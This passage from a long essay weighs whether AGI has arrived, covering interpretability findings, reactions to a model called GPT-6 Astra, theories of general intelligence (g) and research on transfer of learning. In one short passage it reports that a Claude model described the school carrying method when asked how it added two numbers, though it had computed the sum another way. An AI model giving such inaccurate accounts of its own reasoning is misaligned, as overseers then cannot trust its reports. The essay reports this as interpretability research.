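Maudlin goes further and says that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers. The table does not show this, because a language model is not a table. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, a conversation of 100 tokens could go 10^100 ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that the table is too big to build and says that this does not affect his conceptual point, but it does affect what we should infer about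 real systems. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can store replies to only a tiny fraction of the conversations it could have. It must calculate most of its replies, using procedures that each work for many conversations.

### What new problems can show

A lookup table, however large, can't answer a question its makers left out. Success on new problems is therefore evidence of a procedure, but how general a procedure depends on how new the problems are. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons went on to sort pictures they had never seen. They had learned more than a list, but they were still doing one kind of task. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, Walter Quattrociocchi,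 Valerio Capraro and Marcus use this example to show that success on new pictures need not involve flexible reasoning.

It is also hard to know what is new to a system trained on much of what people have published. Language models have solved several of the problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, but a paper quoted by a commenter on Leiter Reports warns that some earlier solutions turned out to be in the literature already. One question had been answered in an offhand remark from 1981. According to the paper, the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it reports on.

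Some later results are harder to dismiss as solutions to overlooked problems. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, a subject that leading mathematicians have studied closely. Even so, a difficult new problem in mathematics may be of a familiar kind to a system trained on a great deal of mathematics.

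Researchers can also examine the procedures directly, the kind of evidence Maudlin considers relevant. Many Transformers contain a mechanism called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the text and raises the probability that the token that followed it will come next. If a story introduces a character called Vorla Tesk, the model can supply "Tesk" the next time it reaches "Vorla", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

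In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the total while another works out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. So the model was calculating, but by a different method from the one it described and the one most people use.

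These findings show that models do more than look up answers, so the objection is wrong if taken literally. But they cover only small pieces of behaviour. Nobody has traced from beginning to end how a large model solves an unfamiliar problem, so tests on new kinds of problem are still the best evidence of how general its procedures are.

### Opinion after GPT-6 Astra

Early in 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). On 3 September, when the company released GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He left others to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was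 a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived, but gave no definition or further evidence, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Earlier in the year he had said that an AI agent would count as AGI if it could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Both men's companies profit from the belief that AGI is here.

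The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed on the day of the release. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, grants that the model looks like a real advance. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, had reported that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games and used them to play. This is better evidence of a world model than correct answers about vases. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs such models, and he felt vindicated. But he said nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize itself said Astra's score was not proof of AGI, because the games in its tests are closed and follow fixed rules, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

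Ben Goertzel, who had answered Deutsch in 2012, told Musser that everything Astra did for him he could do himself, though more slowly, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is an odd complaint if AGI means matching people, since a system that could do whatever an AI researcher can do would be much of the way to AGI.

Two other critics had objected before Astra. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Science* in 2024 that many people who study biological intelligence doubt whether anyone can separate its "cognitive" part from the rest and put it in a machine without a body. The linguist Emily Bender, who helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, argued with Alexander Koller in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It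 can chat convincingly, but when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give useful advice. Language models now give sensible advice about such emergencies, which counts against the prediction, though Bender can still maintain that they don't understand it.

### Definitions and evidence

Whether AGI had arrived by September 2026 depends heavily on the definition.

| What AGI requires | Who holds this | Had any system met it? |
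|---|---|---|
| Attempting an open-ended range of tasks put into words | Agüera y Arcas | Yes, since about 2023 |
| Breadth and depth comparable to one person's | Chen and colleagues | Arguably, for tasks that people can set in writing |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | OpenAI's Charter | Probably not, since Astra scored 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step workflows |
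| Coping reliably with unfamiliar situations and pursuing its own goals | Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus | No for goals, uncertain for reliability |
| Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less | Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher | No |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach can agree on all the facts about today's models and still give opposite answers. Both know that the models were trained on an enormous amount of text, but only Bach thinks this disqualifies them. Chen and Marcus agree that the models have no lasting goals of their own, but disagree about whether AGI needs such goals. *Turing cycles*, a short commentary on the *Nature* article, treats human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so today's models may have it in one sense but not in another.

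Reliability is a factual matter. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the trustworthiness of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. Chen and colleagues say people have false memories and biases too. A commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge runs out, and bets that this would predict their mistakes. He thinks a model's mistakes are less predictable. Researchers could test both claims by asking people and models to rate their own answers, then marking those answers.

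The economic evidence against the claim that AGI already exists is weaker. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is a forecast, and slow adoption could keep the gain small even if the models were very capable. They also write that language models struggle with long tasks, but METR's measurements from 2026 count against this, at least in software.

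## Do human abilities have a common source?

Chen and colleagues assumed that people are generally intelligent, whereas LeCun thinks evolution gave them a set of special talents. Psychologists have argued since 1904 over a related question, whether a general ability is the reason that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

### Spearman's schoolboys

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if one set rises in exact step with the other, 0 if neither tends to rise or fall with the other, and negative if high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) calculated correlations for the 33 boys at a preparatory school, using their age-adjusted class rankings and a ranking of musical talent among the 22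 who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | |

All the correlations between the activities are positive, even the one between music and mathematics. Spearman explained this by proposing that each score depends partly on something common to all the activities and partly on something specific to one of them. If so, the correlation between any two activities is the product of their correlations with the common factor, which are called their loadings.

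The loadings can be calculated from the table. The loading for classics is the square root of its correlation with mathematics (0.70) times its correlation with music (0.63), divided by the correlation between mathematics and music (0.51), which gives 0.93. The same method gives 0.75 for mathematics and 0.68 for music. This proves little, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations, but French provides a test. Its correlation with classics implies a loading of 0.83 / 0.93, or 0.89, so it should correlate at 0.67 with mathematics and 0.60 with music. The actual correlations are 0.67 and 0.57.

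The fit is not always this close, and the sample was tiny, but Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open whether there was one mechanism or several.

Factor analysis extends this reasoning to many tests by finding the loadings that best reproduce the table of correlations. The resulting factor is called g, and the average of its squared loadings is the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for. According to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, correlations between people's scores on different tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, and g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, put the upper end at 60 per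 cent and add that g predicts school results, job performance and health.

The pattern has exceptions. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, notes that real tables often include some correlations that are low, zero or negative. Even a typical correlation leaves much unexplained. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on one test has a two-in-three chance of being in the top half on the other. Similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, so psychologists usually add narrower factors for verbal, spatial and other abilities.

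### Correlations without a general ability

The simplest explanation for g is a single capacity that every test uses. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have proposed mental processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) and brain size. Each has some connection with test scores, but psychologists have not agreed that any of them is the single cause.

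The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised by 1914 that the data did not require a common source, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes, and being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Suppose also that people's abilities vary equally on every process, and that a test score is the sum of a person's abilities on the processes the test uses.

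1. One test uses 60 of the processes, picked at random.
2. Another test also uses 60, picked separately.
3. On average, 60 per cent of the first test's 60 processes are also in the second test, so the two tests share 36.
4. The correlation is the shared variation divided by the variation in either test, which is 36 / 60, or 0.6.

So the two tests correlate at 0.6 with no general ability behind them. More generally, if one test uses a fraction *p* of the processes and another uses a fraction *q*, they correlate at √*p* × √*q*. Like Spearman's product of loadings, this is a product of one number for each test. Factor analysis would therefore find a general factor on which each test's loading was the square root of the fraction of processes it used. *Measuring mental capacity*, a paper on fitting Thomson's model to data, finds that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable,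 although they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

Thomson's critics object that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few processes. Brain damage can also harm one ability and spare the rest, but if every test drew on a random 60 per cent of all processes, losing a few would affect most tests. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, notes that Thomson did not claim to describe how the mind physically works, and argues that his model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. That is fair as a point about statistics, since the sum of all a person's processes behaves much like g. But copying this mind in software would require building a hundred processes instead of one.

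Abilities may also correlate because they help one another grow. A child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, for example, and those strategies make the memory more effective. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) adapted equations that biologists use for species that benefit one another. Each ability grows at the rate

rate of growth of xᵢ = aᵢ xᵢ (1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ xᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ / Kᵢ

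where the sum runs over all the other abilities, and

- xᵢ is the present level of ability i.
- aᵢ sets how fast it grows.
- Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, for example because of the size of the brain area involved.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit, Kᵢ, plus the help it gets from the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. When the abilities didn't help each other, their final levels hardly correlated. When every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05, the abilities grew to an average of about 12 and correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the results well. Two simulated people could do equally well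 overall, one because of a high limit for memory and the other because of a high limit for language.

The model can also explain why tests in the first three years of life barely predict scores at eighteen, since its starting levels do not affect its final ones. But researchers can choose values of M that produce many different patterns of correlation, so a good fit is only modest evidence for the model.

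*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) updates Thomson's idea. Kovacs and Conway think that most tests draw on several executive processes, which control attention and keep a person on task, and on specialised processes for material such as words or shapes. In their theory, tests correlate because they share executive processes, and similar tests correlate more because they also share specialised ones. They simulated scores on this basis, with no single general ability, and a general factor still fitted the results. In a 2019 paper, they conclude that IQ is an index of several abilities. On this view, IQ summarises those abilities without causing them, as a cost-of-living index summarises prices.

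One reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016), argues that the theory supports g instead of opposing it. The two positions are close, since a small set of processes that nearly every test needs would be general in the ordinary sense of the word.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What one person's mind contains |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cause | Every test uses the same capacity | A general capacity and specific skills |
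| Thomson's samples | Any two tests share some processes | Many small, independent processes |
| Mutual reinforcement | Abilities help one another grow | Separate abilities that interact |
| Process overlap | Most tests need the same executive processes | Several executive processes and many specialised ones |

### Differences between people and what they share

All this evidence is about differences between people. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that theories of g nevertheless treat g as something inside each person.

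Neither the presence nor the absence of a g factor can show whether people have a general reasoning mechanism. If everyone had exactly the same mechanism and people differed only in eyesight, vocabulary and memory for numbers, the mechanism would cause no differences in test scores. Factor analysis could not detect it, even if people relied mainly on it in every test. Thomson's example shows the opposite case, a strong g factor without a general mechanism.

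*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) traces the confusion to a long-standing division in psychology between research on the mechanisms people share and research on how people differ. Anyone who wants to reproduce human problem-solving in software needs to understand the shared mechanisms, so evidence about how minds and brains work is more useful than test scores alone.

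### Evidence for specialised parts

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic systems that each handle one kind of information and have little access to what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them.

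Fodor did not think all thought worked this way. To work out why a lamp has gone out, someone may need to remember a storm, an unpaid bill or a child playing near the plug. Almost any knowledge might be relevant, so a module with access to only one kind could not find the cause. He therefore believed in a general part of the mind, but doubted that cognitive science could explain it, largely because of the problem of relevance that also troubled Dreyfus.

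The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went further and argued that reasoning also consists largely of specialised mechanisms that each evolved to solve a problem that mattered to our ancestors. Their best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right.

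Now suppose the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18. About three quarters of people correctly choose "beer" and "16", although the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to a mechanism for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

The experiment shows that human reasoning depends heavily on content, but it is weaker evidence for that mechanism. In 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto got many people to solve versions of the task that involved no cheating by making it clear why the rule-breaking case would matter. A general reasoner that notices some possibilities more easily than others could produce the same pattern.

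Brain damage gives better evidence for specialised parts. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe language impairment who could not reliably tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion". But the men could still subtract numbers in either order and solve problems with brackets, which also depend on structure.

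If one patient loses the ability to speak but can still calculate, that might mean only that speaking is harder and so fails first. The evidence that the two abilities are separate is stronger because other people lose the ability to calculate but still speak well. So at least some abilities depend on separate parts of the brain, which makes it unlikely that one general mechanism produces all human abilities.

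### Evidence for a shared part

The neuroscientist John Duncan has identified a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that he calls the multiple-demand network. In 2013 he, Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people while they did easy and hard versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. In each person, largely the same regions were more active during the hard versions, whatever the task. Nearby language regions did not show this pattern.

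A brain scan cannot show whether different tasks use the same cells, because each point in the image covers a huge number of them. Activity in a region during a task also does not prove that the task needs that region. Studies of patients with brain damage help with the second problem. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 such patients and reported in 2018 that more damage to the multiple-demand network went with a greater loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. Damage to the language network predicted trouble producing words quickly, but not a loss of fluid intelligence. This is better evidence about mechanism than a correlation between test scores, though it is not quite an experiment, because illness does not damage brains at random.

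Duncan thinks the network divides a problem into parts and keeps attention on whatever matters for the current part. In 2017 he and colleagues tested the idea with puzzles in which people had to complete a pattern by combining several simple features. Many people who scored low on a standard test of fluid intelligence found these puzzles hard. When the researchers laid out the same puzzles so that people could deal with one feature at a time, nearly everyone did well. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding and separating the steps.

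The network therefore seems to do something like setting subgoals, the part of problem-solving that GPS automated. It is a good candidate for the executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory, and it may be several mechanisms working together. It cannot solve problems alone, because it needs other parts of the brain for perceptions, memories and words.

### General factors in other animals

In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed evidence that other animals also have a general factor. In one of the best studies, published in 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including navigating a maze and avoiding a shock. A single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their performance. Burkart and colleagues concluded that the evidence was fairly strong for rodents and some primates, but that few other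 species had been studied well enough.

They also questioned the common argument that fast, automatic skills in adults must come from evolved modules, since practice can produce the same result. Fluent readers cannot look at a familiar word without reading it, although humans did not evolve a module for reading. A general ability to learn can therefore produce specialised parts.

Later work weakened the case for a general factor in animals. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of 0.185, far below the human figure. Mice that are good at mazes may also be good at avoiding shocks, but no mouse can learn chess, so even a strong general factor would not show that a species could solve a wide range of problems.

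### A general factor across AI models

Researchers have recently applied factor analysis to AI models, treating each model as if it were a person taking a set of tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation covered by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

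These figures are all higher than the usual range for people. Ilić and Gignac found that the models' scores correlated at 0.73 on average. They suggest the correlations were this high partly because many of the tests were very long, which reduces the effect of chance, and because none measured spatial ability. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many popular tests measure much the same thing.

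The way companies make models could produce a general factor even without a general mechanism. Suppose a company sells ten models of different sizes, each with one part that handles law and a separate part that handles arithmetic. In the larger models, both parts are larger, and the models were trained on more text about both subjects. Scores in law and arithmetic will then correlate across the ten models, although no part of any model handles both subjects.

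Model size explains only part of the variation in general scores. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation, or about 35 per cent if larger models gain less from each extra parameter. Training data probably matters too. Most models learn from similar collections of text, and many developers start from someone else's trained model, so its strengths and weaknesses carry over to their versions. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, which cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, but many of those left must still have been closely related.

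Newer models also tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent. He suggests that models have become more specialised since companies began training them to reason at length. On four tests, the factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four later ones. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

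Some of the correlation may come from procedures, such as multiplication, that models use for many tasks. Researchers could look for these procedures by disabling part of a model and recording which abilities get worse, much as Woolgar and colleagues recorded the effects of brain damage.

### What this means for a general program

The g factor does not show that people have a single master algorithm for programmers to copy. Deutsch hoped that one missing idea might be enough, whereas Goertzel expected general intelligence to come from many subsystems working together. Evidence from the brain fits Goertzel's view better, because people seem to combine specialised parts with a shared system that divides problems and directs attention. A simpler design might still work for a program.

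GPS had a version of the shared system but almost nothing for it to direct, so a person had to describe each puzzle in detail. A language model has learned a great deal that such a system could use, and training it to reason at length may also teach it to divide up problems, without anyone having to label one part of the program "general intelligence".

If human abilities reinforce one another, developers might produce a broad ability by training a system on many skills that help one another, instead of looking for a single skill behind them all. Whether that would work depends on how much learning one skill helps with another. Researchers can measure this by teaching people one skill and then testing them on another, but they cannot infer it from correlations between test scores.

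## Does human learning carry over from one kind of problem to another?

In psychology, transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Transfer is near if the two tasks are similar, as when practice at remembering digits improves memory for letters, and far if they are not, as when chess lessons improve a child's arithmetic. Similarity varies by degree, so the boundary between near and far transfer is a matter of judgement.

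### Guessing the size of a rectangle

Schools long taught Latin and geometry partly in the belief that hard subjects strengthen the mind in general, as exercise strengthens the body. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They first tested how well people could guess the areas of various shapes. Then they had them practise on rectangles of between 10 and 100 square centimetres, telling them the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, people had become much better at judging the rectangles. When tested again on the other shapes, they had improved less, and some had not improved at all.

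Skill did not spread evenly even between adjacent sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. This person had guessed each size just ten times, so luck could explain some such jumps. Thorndike and Woodworth calculated odds of 7 to 1 against luck explaining all the large jumps in that person's results, and much longer odds in four of the six series they examined.

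Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks have "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle can compare a triangle with it, and someone who has noticed that they always guess too low can add a little to every guess. On this account, the mind has no general power of observation that practice could strengthen. They also noted that they had measured only how well people did on the second task, and that practice might instead help people learn that task faster.

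### What chess masters remember

Chess masters seem to have exceptional memories. In a test that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot made famous, players look at a position from a real game for a few seconds and then rebuild it from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, masters and grandmasters placed about 93 per cent of them correctly. Players one class below master managed about 72 per cent, good amateurs about half, and novices about a third.

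In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon gave this test to three players, ranging from a master to a novice, and showed them each position for five seconds. The master's advantage vanished when the pieces were placed at random. In an example from the Chess Programming Wiki, a beginner sees a castled king and rook, a bishop beside them and the three pawns around it as six pieces, while a club player sees a single familiar pattern, or chunk. By the usual estimate, a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Players also remember less of a real position when it is mirrored, which suggests that each chunk includes the squares its pieces stand on.

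The experiment had only three players, and Simon later helped to correct its result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) found that better players do remember random positions better. But the advantage is slight, and a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance. Years of chess therefore give a player a large stock of chess patterns and hardly any extra memory for anything else. This is also evidence for Simon's reply to Dreyfus that an expert's intuition is recognition.

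Beginners seem to start building a stock of chess patterns early. In a study of new players that PsyPost describes, researchers tested general abilities with a task whose rules changed without warning, a test of mentally rotating shapes, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also tested how well people recognised patterns in forty chess positions, half of them random. According to the report, early progress in chess comes from pattern recognition.

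### Brain training and its control groups

Companies sell exercises that promise to improve thinking in general, usually by training working memory. In 2019 Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined the results of ten earlier or recalculated reviews, which covered 332 samples and 21,968 people. Besides working-memory exercises, the programmes included video games, music lessons, chess lessons, and games that mix physical and mental exercise. The reviewers expressed each result as an effect size:

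effect size = (average gain of the trained group − average gain of the control group) / spread of scores before training

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average gains, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation on a reasoning test is 15 points, and the trained group gains 6 points while the control group gains 3, the effect size is 0.2.

People usually do better the second time they take a test, even without training in between. A passive control group, which carries on with ordinary life, accounts for this effect but not for the possibility that trained people try harder because they expect to have improved. An active control group does some other demanding activity, such as searching pictures for hidden shapes, so its members also have reason to expect improvement.

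| Effect size | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Active control groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, from any of the programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Publication bias is the tendency of journals to publish successes and of researchers to leave failures unpublished. Near transfer still appears when reviewers correct for this bias and use the stricter, active control groups. Far transfer is already small, shrinks by two thirds with active control groups, and disappears when reviewers also correct for publication bias. With active control groups, the effect size falls from 0.19 to 0.03 for music lessons and from 0.13 to 0.05 for chess lessons, though only three chess studies had such groups.

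The zero in the last column is less exact than it looks, because Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero when their main test found no sign of a real effect, which makes zeros more likely. But the 0.04 for active control groups does not depend on that rule, and a benefit that small would move an average person from ahead of 50 per cent of untrained people to ahead of only about 52 per cent. The earlier, larger results probably came from small studies. The typical group had about 20 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.8.

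Even the near transfer may not reflect better memory. People may just learn tricks, such as grouping digits, that work on one family of tests. This would explain why Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* found that the more closely a test resembled the training, the more children improved on it. If their working memory had grown, they should have improved at reasoning too, since the two abilities are correlated. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) reviewed 50 studies of this commercial training programme and found almost no far transfer.

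Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". That goes beyond their data, which come mostly from short courses and from tests taken as soon as training ended. A result from February 2026 is harder to reconcile with their claim. In the 1990s, an American trial called ACTIVE randomly assigned 2,802 older people to train their memory, reasoning or speed of visual attention, or to do nothing. Twenty years later, people who did the speed training and later took refresher sessions had about a quarter fewer diagnoses of dementia than the group that did nothing. The other kinds of training made no clear difference. If the result holds up, a narrow exercise can have a wide effect on health. But the control group did nothing, and avoiding dementia is not the same as getting better at unfamiliar problems.

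### The tumour and the fortress

Training studies test whether practice raises a person's general problem-solving ability. Transfer can also happen in a single step, when somebody uses the solution to one problem to solve another. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker.

A doctor has a patient with a tumour in the stomach and cannot operate. Certain rays will destroy the tumour if they reach it at high intensity, but at that intensity they will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. At low intensity they harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

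One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up to a strong dose only where they meet. Few people think of it, so Gick and Holyoak gave their volunteers a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress, and many roads lead to it from different directions. All the roads are mined, so that a small group can pass but a whole army would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they arrive at the fortress together.

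In one experiment, students who thought they were in a memory study memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, then tried the tumour puzzle. Some received a hint that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how.

| What people had | People tested | Solved it with converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story among two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The story among two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

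The first row comes from a separate experiment, and the groups in the other two rows were small, but the difference between 20 and 92 per cent is too large to be due to chance. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped.

The gap between the second and third rows shows that using the story takes two separate abilities. People have to notice that the story is relevant and then work out that the army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. With the hint, nearly everyone managed the second step. Forgetting cannot explain why the others failed, because both groups remembered about 33 of the story's 43 points. They could have applied the solution but did not think of using the story. The true rate without a hint may be even lower than 20 per cent, because only three people gave the answer,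 and two of them gave it incompletely and said they had not thought of using the stories.

People noticed the connection more often when the fortress story was the only one they had memorised. In that experiment, 43 per cent found the answer before any hint, and 76 per cent had found it by the end. In ordinary life, though, a useful story is mixed in with everything else a person has learned. A hint that points to three stories leaves only three things to check, but someone with a real problem gets no such hint. This problem of relevance troubled Dreyfus and Fodor, and people handle it badly in these experiments. They need someone to tell them where to look, somewhat as Ernst and Newell had to specify what mattered for GPS.

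People do sometimes notice a distant connection unaided. One volunteer, asked how he had solved the puzzle, said he had been thinking about an advertisement for expensive light bulbs. The company mended broken filaments by aiming lasers from all sides, which fused the filament where they met without damaging the glass. He had also just read the fortress story, so it is impossible to tell which gave him the idea.

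An analogy can also hinder problem-solving. Of the people who had read no story, 28 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue in some way, compared with only 2 per cent of those who had read about the fortress. In another experiment, people first had to solve the general's problem themselves. Many proposed sending small groups down one road, one after another, and they were three times as likely as the others to suggest giving the patient weak rays one after another. This does not work, because the healthy tissue receives the same total dose as the tumour.

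### How much the surface matters

Much of the difficulty comes from differences between subjects. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics or programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next, but that people seldom make such connections between subjects that look different. Even a change of setting may eliminate transfer, as when people read the stories in one setting and meet the tumour puzzle in another six minutes later. Gick and Holyoak (1983) reported that comparing two stories with the same structure helps. This is probably because a person who has worked out what an army and a fire brigade have in common remembers the principle rather than the details of the story.

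George Ernst, who had tested GPS on many puzzles, found the same weakness in people. In 1974 he, Stephen Reed and Ranan Banerji gave volunteers two river-crossing puzzles with closely related structures. Solving the first helped with the second only when the researchers explained how the two corresponded.

The clearest recent evidence comes from a study of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, which Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Nearly all of the children could work out in their heads what a customer owed for several items at different prices, but they could not do sums that were no harder when these were written as a school would write them. The 471 schoolchildren who had never worked in a market did better on simple written sums, but only 1 per cent could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children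 solved. Each group could use arithmetic mainly in the form in which they had learned it.

### Learning to learn

Thorndike and Woodworth had left open whether practice might make people faster at learning something new. In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow found such an effect in monkeys. He showed a monkey two objects, one with food under it, and let it lift only one. He presented the same pair several times, always with the food under the same object, and then switched to a new pair. According to Medin (1972), each monkey worked through 344 such problems.

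The monkeys could only guess on the first trial of each problem, so Harlow measured how often they were right on the second. In the early problems they did little better than chance, but by the end they were right more than nine times out of ten. They had learned to repeat the first choice if it was rewarded and otherwise switch, a rule that applied even to objects they had never seen. A memoir of Harlow published by the National Academies describes this as the process by which animals "learn to learn".

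By the last of 343 problems, Harlow's monkeys needed only one trial to learn a problem, where they had once needed dozens. An experiment that measured only first attempts would have missed this improvement, because the monkeys were still guessing on the first trial. All the problems were of one kind, however, so the monkeys had become fast learners of that kind only.

School is the longest and broadest training that most people receive. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people to estimate how an extra year of school affects intelligence test scores. More able children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study that try to avoid this.

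| Comparison | Gain from each extra year, in IQ points |
|---|---|
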